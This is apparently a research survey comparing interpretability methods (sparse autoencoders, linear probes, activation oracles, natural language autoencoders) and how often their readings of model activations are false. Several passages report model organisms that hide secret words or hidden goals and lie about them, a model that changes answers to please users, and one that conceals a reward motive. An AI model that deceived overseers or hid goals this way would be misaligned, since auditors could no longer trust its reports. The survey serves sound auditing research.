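With 20 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes for sentiment in BERT. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomized copies, so a plain probe can fail this test too.

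An SAE test would require a new SAE for each copy. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per SAE on one GPU, so 20 copies would take ten days. A low p-value would show that a finding depends on what the network learned, but not that the dictionary is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues consider this lack of uniqueness the deeper problem.

### Do labels predict when features fire?

Labels can also be wrong for features of trained models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the single feature in a Gemma-2-9B SAE that best solved each of many classification tasks. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who relied on the label would have reported the wrong concept.

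Another feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase. The label was accurate for the examples it was based on but too broad as a general description of the feature.

Larger tests give mixed results. Paulo and Belrose tested the labels of about 65,000 Pythia features on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, where guessing would score about 0.5. The labels scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 0.90 for their trained SAE on Gemma-2-2B, but 0.88 for the version whose directions stayed near their random start. The two studies' scores may differ partly because of the language models that wrote and tested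 the labels, since changing those models can considerably change the same SAE's score.

These scores combine two errors that matter differently to an auditor. Let r be the share of activating texts that the label fits, and q the share of non-activating texts that it wrongly fits. Then

accuracy = (r + 1 − q) / 2

When a feature fires and the auditor reads off its label, the resulting statement is false in a fraction 1 − r of cases. An accuracy of 0.90 could mean that the statement is never false (r = 1, q = 0.2) or that it is false a fifth of the time (r = 0.8, q = 0). Researchers could easily report r and q separately.

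Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that averaging over features can mislead too. Suppose an SAE has 990 well-labeled features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and 10 meaningless ones that each fire on half of all tokens. Then 99% of the labels are good, but on a typical token an auditor sees about one well-labeled feature and five meaningless ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each label's score by how often its feature fires.

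### SAE features against plain probes

If SAE features captured a model's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should ignore irrelevant patterns and work well on new kinds of data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on a version of Gemma 2 9B, using classifiers to detect prompts in which the user wants to do harm. The new data came from different sources and included jailbreak methods absent from training and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

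An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit the training data well. Classifiers that used about 20 features fit it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE evidently lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower in AUROC than one trained on the originals when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on new data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also consider it possible that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it.

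Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard kinds of classifier, then picked again with SAE classifiers added. The second time, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 datasets, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAEs also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, for example because it had been translated, the SAE classifiers often generalized worse than a linear probe.

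Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs when a classifier used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues failed to replicate it. Their SAE classifiers beat the standard ones just 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token. Letting the SAE classifiers use the whole text raised this to 19.6% on 60 datasets, but it fell to 8.7% when the standard classifiers could use the whole text too.

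These studies report AUROCs, not false positive rates, but they show that the best available SAE feature for a property usually detects it less well than a probe trained to do so.

### Finding what nobody asked about

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these contests favor probes, because somebody had already named the property and collected examples of it. An SAE can reveal a property that nobody had thought of.

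In the DeepMind project, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods. The SAE therefore helped clean the data on which the linear probe later outperformed it.

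Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a punctuation feature led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Another feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences where they differed really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them.

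On the mislabeled sentences, this one feature did better than a linear probe trained on the original labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that they could identify the same problems in both datasets with a linear probe, for instance by running it over millions of tokens of ordinary text to see where it scored highest. They had already noticed the problems through the SAE, though, which made them easier to find again.

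In this kind of work, a false finding does little harm because the feature only suggests where to look, and a person can then check by counting the question marks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that most of these discoveries concern datasets rather than models, but they still see promise in SAEs for investigating puzzling model behavior and perhaps for audits.

### A middle tool without a middle error rate

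The studies don't measure a common false positive rate, so they can't show that SAEs fall between probes and verbalizers. An unlabeled SAE can't produce a made-up line of verse, because it outputs only numbers. Once its features are labeled, its output can be specific and false, such as "scientists" for a text about Italy. Because labels stay fixed, one good test could expose such an error for all future readings.

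A probe is safer than an SAE when someone can name the property and give examples of it in advance. Ranking methods by expressiveness would predict this, but computing power can't be the reason, since a single SAE feature computes little more than a linear probe does. The SAE's problems come from using a dictionary that wasn't trained for the question, choosing among tens of thousands of features, and relying on a language model to label the chosen feature. Wider dictionaries, which offer more possible statements, also had more feature absorption and less agreement between runs.

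Expressiveness alone doesn't determine how much to trust an SAE's findings, because they also depend on how its features are labeled. Two people can label the same SAE's features differently, and one may get mostly true statements while the other gets mostly false ones. A feature whose label has proved accurate on new texts, including texts where the feature should not activate, can deserve more trust than a linear probe that nobody has tested outside its training data.

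## Do question-answering verbalizers report the model's state or their own guesses?

An auditor can test an SAE's fixed labels in advance, but can judge a verbalizer only by its record on questions with known answers. A good record is weak evidence that the verbalizer reports the model's state if it could have guessed those answers without the activations.

### From untrained readers to activation oracles

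The earliest verbalizers were ordinary language models with no extra training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, take an activation from the target model and give a second model, often a copy of the target, a prompt such as "The country of origin for x". They replace the second model's activation at x with the one from the target, and the second model continues the sentence.

Language models don't normally receive such vectors as input, which limits how well this works. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced at the end of 2024, trains a model for the task. Barez and colleagues explain that a commercial language model writes the training material: instructions for the target model, questions about them and the answers. For example, when the instruction is to talk like a pirate, the verbalizer learns to answer a question about the assistant's tone from the target model's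 activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a movie review is positive. They also had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. Activations from different layers differ in length, so they rescale each activation v before adding it to the placeholder's own vector h:

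h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length.

They tested the oracles on model organisms that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo, but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model followed hidden, encoded instructions. The oracle was right about this model 59% of the time, compared with 52%, but prompting the model to reveal its secret worked even better.

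The secret word appeared nowhere in the prompts, and the oracle had no list of candidates, so it could hardly have reached 21% accuracy by guessing, and at least some of its answers must come from the activations. But it was wrong about four times out of five, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often answers when its confidence is low. In Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers add that oracles might be "too expressive" and could infer, for example, that a user is Irish from facts the target model never connected.

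### Correct answers without any activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the questions earlier researchers used to evaluate verbalizers can be answered without activations. The questions covered facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company that developed a product. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the target model's input text and the question, but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

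| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The baseline ties or beats both verbalizers, so a high score on these questions is not evidence that a verbalizer has found anything beyond the input. The verbalizers never saw the text, so any information they had about it came from the activations. On Llama, though, the LatentQA verbalizer beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76). This could be because it found extra information, or just because it was trained to answer briefly, since an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

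The Patchscopes scores are not very reliable. The Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same test in sequence instead of in parallel on several processors.

They also tested text inversion directly by training a copy of Llama to reconstruct the input from its activations, then giving the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model. With the activations of every token, the reconstruction was almost perfect and the average accuracy was again 0.64. A single activation preserved much less of the input. T5, a smaller model, turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on T5's reconstructions had an average accuracy of about 0.3, not far below Patchscopes.

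### What verbalizers report about invented people

To find out where the answers come from, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target model had learned, so they created PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 fictional people with six attributes each. It has three versions. In the original version, the attributes suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are all invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

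For each version, they trained a target model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They then gave it a prompt that contained only a name ("My name is Mohammad Aziz") and asked the verbalizers about the person. These are the accuracies for country of origin on Llama:

| | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
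| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The LatentQA verbalizer did well only when the person's name indicated the correct country. Li and colleagues also found that its answers about the shuffled target model matched the original attributes 94% of the time. It usually placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, for example, even though the target model had been trained to place this person in France.

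Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers often rely on their own knowledge. This is probably correct, but the shuffled test doesn't prove it. The target model is also a Llama model, and it learned from ordinary text that the name is common in Pakistan. Its activations may still have carried that association. If so, "Pakistan" faithfully reported something in the model, though not what the researchers were looking for.

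A reverse test avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizers on the fantasy facts and had them read an ordinary Llama model that had never been trained on them. A verbalizer that reported only the target model's knowledge would have scored zero. Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, depending on the attribute and the method.

Luck explains part of this. Each attribute in this test had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned the list could guess right about a tenth of the time. Patchscopes also gets 32 attempts, because it inserts the activation into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. If each output independently had a 1% chance of containing the answer by luck, at least one would contain it 27.5% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). In a check on the shuffled data, Llama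 produced 32 answers per question without any activations and named the right board game for 19% of people, compared with 27% for Patchscopes. But the LatentQA verbalizer gets only one attempt, and its score of 0.45 on favorite foods in the reverse test is hard to explain by luck.

The zeros on the fantasy data are also weaker evidence than they seem. A prompt that contains only a name is unlikely to make the target model retrieve a favorite board game, so the activations may not have contained the answer. A test with 200 invented people suggests that the activations contained little of this information. Li and colleagues taught the verbalizers facts about 160 of these people, trained linear probes on the same 160, and tested every method on the other 40. Over the six attributes, the probes averaged 0.25, the LatentQA verbalizer 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35, so the simplest tool, the probes,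 had no advantage when the training and test data were matched. For countries, the target model itself gave the right answer only 20% of the time, so low scores there don't reflect a failure of the methods.

Broader training seems to help a little. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled dataset and found that activation oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but most of its answers were still wrong.

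### Vague answers and confident inventions

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on harder problems. The researchers asked 77 questions about a model's reasoning in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic, and a language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. An auditor can't test such an answer, because it would fit almost any state of the target model. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

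Three of their tasks ruled out text inversion, because the nearby text didn't contain the answer. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was.
- The target model changed its answer to suit a user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.
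- The target model worked on problems with or without a crucial piece of information. The oracle received activations from identical phrases in both situations and gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack. But when the researchers changed an earlier step so that the model backtracked for a different reason, the correct answers mostly repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations. The oracles' own knowledge was also a problem. When asked what Chinese models were withholding about censored topics, an oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Jakkli and colleagues therefore recommend running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

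Bauer and colleagues dispute the result about user preferences. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question, which keeps accuracy near 50% even if they give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On their version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC and got 0.60, though on only 20 prompts.

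As with linear probes, a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an oracle that read eight model organisms as they denied their hidden goals. Its AUROC for separating lies from honest answers ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. But with a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, it caught only 6% of one model's lies and 13% to 99% of the other seven models' lies.

### Training that rewards guessing

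Bauer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA questions. Many concern a specific detail of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain. The oracle still has to produce the expected answer during training, so it may learn to guess. For their replacement dataset, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the target model's activations on that text.

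To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests released in June 2026. One test uses activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers change. On a scale where guessing scores 0, replacing the LatentQA questions raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as using activations from more layers and adding them at greater strength, raised it to 0.435.

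The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The new questions at first led the oracle to invent more, apparently because it made more specific claims. With the later changes, the score for avoiding inventions rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The oracle also invented less as it received activations from more tokens.

Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In an early run, a model given the text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though Bauer and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence.

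In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared verbalizers and showed how much the training task matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 250 one-sentence summaries of medical cases and asked the verbalizers for the patient's name. Three kinds of question-answering verbalizer, including an activation oracle and a LatentQA verbalizer, gave the right name at most 9% of the time and an invented name 87% to 99% of the time.

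Zhao and colleagues then trained the same base model to reconstruct the input without seeing any question, and had a separate model answer from the reconstruction. This method got the name right at most 3% of the time, but it made one up only 6% to 10% of the time. No method could recover the names, and the methods differed mainly in how often they made one up.

The reconstructions also have weaknesses. After four rounds of training meant to improve them, the method identified the patient's sex only 70% of the time, no better than with no information, while the question-answering verbalizers were almost always right. The comparison also concerns only the input text, so it can't show which method better reports the target model's conclusions.

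### Can a confidence score identify the guesses?

An unreliable oracle would still be useful if an auditor could tell which answers to believe. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with four oracles and models that hid one of 20 secret words. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, they sorted N answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

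ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. A perfectly calibrated score has an error of 0.

They compared the probability the oracle assigned to its answer, the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed, and the number the oracle wrote when asked for its confidence. They also had it choose from the list of 20 words by scoring each one.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
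|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | | |
| Word probability | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.037 | 0.151 |
| Agreement of 20 answers | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| Written confidence | 0.582 | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.562 |
| Choice from the list | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.131 |
| **Accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| Free answer | 41 | 23 | 22 | 43 |
| Choice from the list | 65 | 53 | 59 | 55 |

Agreement was far better calibrated than word probability on Qwen3-8B, but clearly worse on Gemma-2-9B and about the same on the other two models. Sampling with more randomness reduced the error on Gemma-2-9B from 0.177 to 0.054, and five secret words with known answers were enough to find a good setting. The written confidence was useless for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, when a model was hiding the word "blue", an oracle's written confidence was 100% for both a correct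 answer and an incorrect one.

Agreement between samples can also be used to filter answers. On a similar secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight out of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases. It also removes only guesses that vary, so the answers of a verbalizer that always places Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan would pass.

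All four oracles were more accurate when they chose from a list, and two were more than twice as accurate. Almost all the wrong free answers were words outside the list, including generic ones like "secret" and "password". On those same samples, the oracles picked the right word from the list between a third and half of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. They had evidently extracted more from the activations than their free answers revealed. But as Torrielli and colleagues point out, an auditor searching for an unknown objective has no such list.

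Unlike a list of 20 words, a leading question favors one answer. Li and colleagues gave a LatentQA verbalizer the activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked for the official currency, adding that it "must be" the shekel. The verbalizer answered that it was the shekel.

The wording of a question can affect an oracle's accuracy even when it isn't meant to mislead. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that an oracle predicted a model's answer correctly in 2 of 16 cases when asked openly what the answer would be, in 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and in 11 when asked whether it would say "walk" or "drive". The activations were the same for all three questions. But guessing at random between two options would be right 8 times on average, so some of the improvement may be luck.

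### How much expressiveness is to blame

The patient-name results are the best evidence that expressiveness doesn't explain all of this. Some verbalizers almost always invented a name and one rarely did, even though they all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They had the same stored knowledge and could all write free text, but they differed in training and in whether they saw the question.

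Training also mattered more than size for recovering information. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter reader scored 0.62 overall at recovering information from Llama's activations, while a LatentQA verbalizer built on Llama itself scored 0.48.

Training can even suppress a correct answer. Bersia and Gaintseva tested their oracles on a target model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. When the researchers undid this training's changes to a group of middle layers, the suppressed word became more probable again. The oracle's size stayed the same, so size can't explain why the word's probability had been low.

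Most of the vagueness and invented detail therefore seems to come from training data and from questions that demand or suggest an answer, though nobody has measured exactly how much each contributes. These errors still require free-text output, since a linear probe could never invent a patient's name.

Expressiveness is a more direct cause of error when a verbalizer answers from its own knowledge instead of the target model's. A verbalizer can guess that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan only if it has learned which names are common there. Better training questions may discourage such guesses, but they don't remove the knowledge behind them, and a larger verbalizer will usually have more of that knowledge.

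An auditor can estimate how much this matters for a given question by asking it again without the activations. In the secret-word tests, no method could be right more than 5% of the time without the activations, so the oracles' 22% to 65% accuracy must come largely from the target model. An auditor can also compare models that process the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with NLAs and got different answers for three models with different secrets, which text inversion can't explain. If an answer stays the same without activations or with another model's activations, it isn't evidence about the model under audit, even if it's true.

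## Does rebuilding the activation show that an explanation is true?

A leading question can push an activation oracle toward a guess. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets no question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that its statements are stronger evidence for that reason. NLA training also seems to include a check on the output, because a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. It can do this only if the description contains a good deal of information about the activation, but a description can be informative without being true.

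### Training by round trip

The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model that ends at the layer the activation came from. It receives the description in a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the prompt's last token into the rebuilt activation, ĥ.

Training begins with a warm start, because the verbalizer produces nonsense without one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of the text so far. The prompt asked for the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. Claude had access to the text but not the activation, so the summaries are guesses about what a model might represent. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor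 to produce the activation from the summary.

Reinforcement learning follows:

1. The verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor R turns it into ĥ = R(z).
3. The description earns a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², which is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.
4. Training makes high-reward descriptions more likely and, separately, adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

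An additional penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, as for SAEs. Always predicting the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for Claude models reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

### Why false additions go unpunished

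The reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true. If the verbalizer adds a false claim f to a description z, its reward changes by

‖h − R(z)‖² − ‖h − R(z + f)‖²

A claim doesn't change the reward if the reconstructor ignores it, and it raises the reward if it moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original. For the rhyming couplet about the carrot, the NLA quoted a line about a short, sweet verse, but the line wasn't in the prompt. The false quotation may still have given the reconstructor correct information, namely that the text was light verse.

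Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows that a description has enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, directions to "the yellow house next to the church" can get a visitor to the right door even if the house is beige.

The reward doesn't require readable English either. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the explained variance went up.

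### How often the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each description and compared them with the text. Haiku made some mistakes, so the percentages are approximate.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
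| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a certain quotation | 24% |

Most specific claims were therefore false, though usually related to the text. For instance, the NLA named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one.

Repetition and reconstruction error both help to identify true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on each text's last ten tokens, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. But the ten descriptions aren't independent, because the same verbalizer produced them all from the same passage, so a mistaken association could recur too. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the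 text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Individual cases varied so much, however, that reconstruction error is only a weak check on any single claim.

All of these results cover claims about the input text, so the error rate for claims about the model's thinking could be higher or lower.

Other evidence has supported some claims about the model's thinking in individual cases. In one test, a tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate analysis of how SAE features influenced the answer supported that explanation.

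### An NLA that started out false

If reconstruction rewarded truth, an NLA that began with false descriptions should produce true ones as it learned to rebuild activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. They trained another the same way, except that they told Claude to write warm-start summaries that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged both NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts.

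| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

In the experiment, a "plausible" claim is one that fits the text, because nobody knows what the model was computing. The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the second NLA slightly more accurate, but more than 99% of its claims were still false.

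The false claims may not have carried much of the information. Even when Claude wrote false summaries, it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, scored 0.67. A few true words about the end of the text may therefore be enough for a good score. The false claims could also have followed patterns that the reconstructor learned to interpret.

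Reinforcement learning does remove some false statements. In another version of the experiment, every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage. Within 100 training steps, it had disappeared from all the descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives no information about any of them, and it takes up space in a description of limited length. A false claim that varies with the text can be informative, so training doesn't necessarily remove it.

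### One false word in a good description

Denamganaï tested whether reconstruction can at least rank a true description above a false one, using a released NLA for a Qwen2.5-7B model and activations from real chatbot conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate description c into an activation R(c), and the description's score was cos(R(c), h), the cosine similarity between R(c) and the original activation h. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as the true one.

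This description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model write near-copies with one false claim. For example, the model changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. Over 35 conversations, the original description beat these near-copies only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is compatible with guessing.

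Making one claim in a description false barely increased the error in the rebuilt activation, measured as its angle from the true one. With the original description, this angle was already about 22 degrees. A near-copy with one false claim added 0.06 degrees, while another conversation's description added 23.86. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim.

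The 60.2% figure has a weakness, which is that the original description may not have been true. Denamganaï assumes that it was, but most specific claims by NLAs seem to be false. Suppose the original claim is true in a share t of cases. Even a perfect judge would have to guess when both versions are false, so it would prefer the original in

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

of cases. If t is 0.24, the rate for specific details in the Opus 4.6 test, a perfect judge would score 62%. The result could therefore come from false originals as well as from an insensitive reconstructor. The angles still point to insensitivity. If changes from one false claim to another averaged out to zero, and only a quarter of the originals were true, falsifying a true claim would add about 0.24 degrees, which is still much less than a light paraphrase.

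### Flipping 1,517 claims

Dingeto measured how much reconstruction depends on each claim, whether or not the claim is true. The test changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and recorded the drop in a rescaled similarity,

score = (cos(ĥ, h) − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and activations from other texts. The original descriptions scored 0.84. Only 2.1% of 1,517 claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.9%. With a stricter threshold of 0.10 the share was 1.6%, and with a looser one of 0.02 it was 4.2%.

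Dingeto treats these shares as lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar method detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activations. The result also depends on careful editing. An alternative editing model often changed more than the chosen claim, which made reconstruction seem to depend on about seven times as many claims.

Hiding all the content words reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.04, so together they matter a great deal. A description can evidently convey the general topic through many words, so no single detail makes much difference.

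Many of the details may not have been in the activations. Linear probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. If an activation holds only the topic, a verbalizer that learned to write detailed summaries during the warm start must get the details from another source.

### False words that carry information

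In another experiment, Dingeto found that false words can become part of a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Dingeto trained small models on templated stories, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. In each story, a named character visits a place with an object, then does something and finds something. The activation came from a point before the last two events, so it couldn't contain them.

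The table shows one description, which had a reconstruction score of 0.94.

| | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (later) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Find (later) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three false words improved the reconstruction, while the true name hardly affected it. The verbalizer and reconstructor seem to have learned to use "mirror" as a signal for something in the activation, even though the word doesn't describe the story.

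Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been exposed to the verbalizer's output. In the parts of the description that carried codes, the share of claims that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Reconstruction still depended on the true claims, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

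### Do released NLAs use private codes?

The evidence from NLAs for real language models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and these reductions didn't grow during training. In Dingeto's test of the released Qwen NLA, descriptions kept 89% of the original score when paraphrased and 83% when words were replaced with synonyms.

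Denamganaï expected to find a private code but didn't. When an outside model rewrote a description, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the description was replaced with one from another conversation. However, about 5% of rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in their wording indicated which ones would. The outside model was also closely related to the NLA, so the two may share some conventions.

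These results make a code based on exact words unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a code based on meanings. If a reconstructor has learned to treat "market" as a sign of a forest, it might treat "bazaar" the same way, and a paraphrase test would miss the code.

A better test is to give one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin in which a reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's NLA. The switch made reconstruction worse by about as much as undoing roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Much of the information therefore seems to be in ordinary English that any reconstructor can use. Anurin concludes that the released NLAs mostly summarize the preceding text, with many invented quotations.

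### What steering adds

Editing the descriptions gives stronger evidence that they can capture something the model uses. In the couplet experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time, but the edit may simply have made the new word more likely.

A second experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers would be rewarded, and a user then asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the system prompt, then used the edit to steer the model at that token, as before. The model gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random vector had a smaller effect. The edit didn't contain the answer, so it must have affected the output less directly than by promoting a word.

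Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to being told in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. This would show that the state affects which number the model chooses, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. It could equally represent the instructions or a tendency to produce certain outputs.

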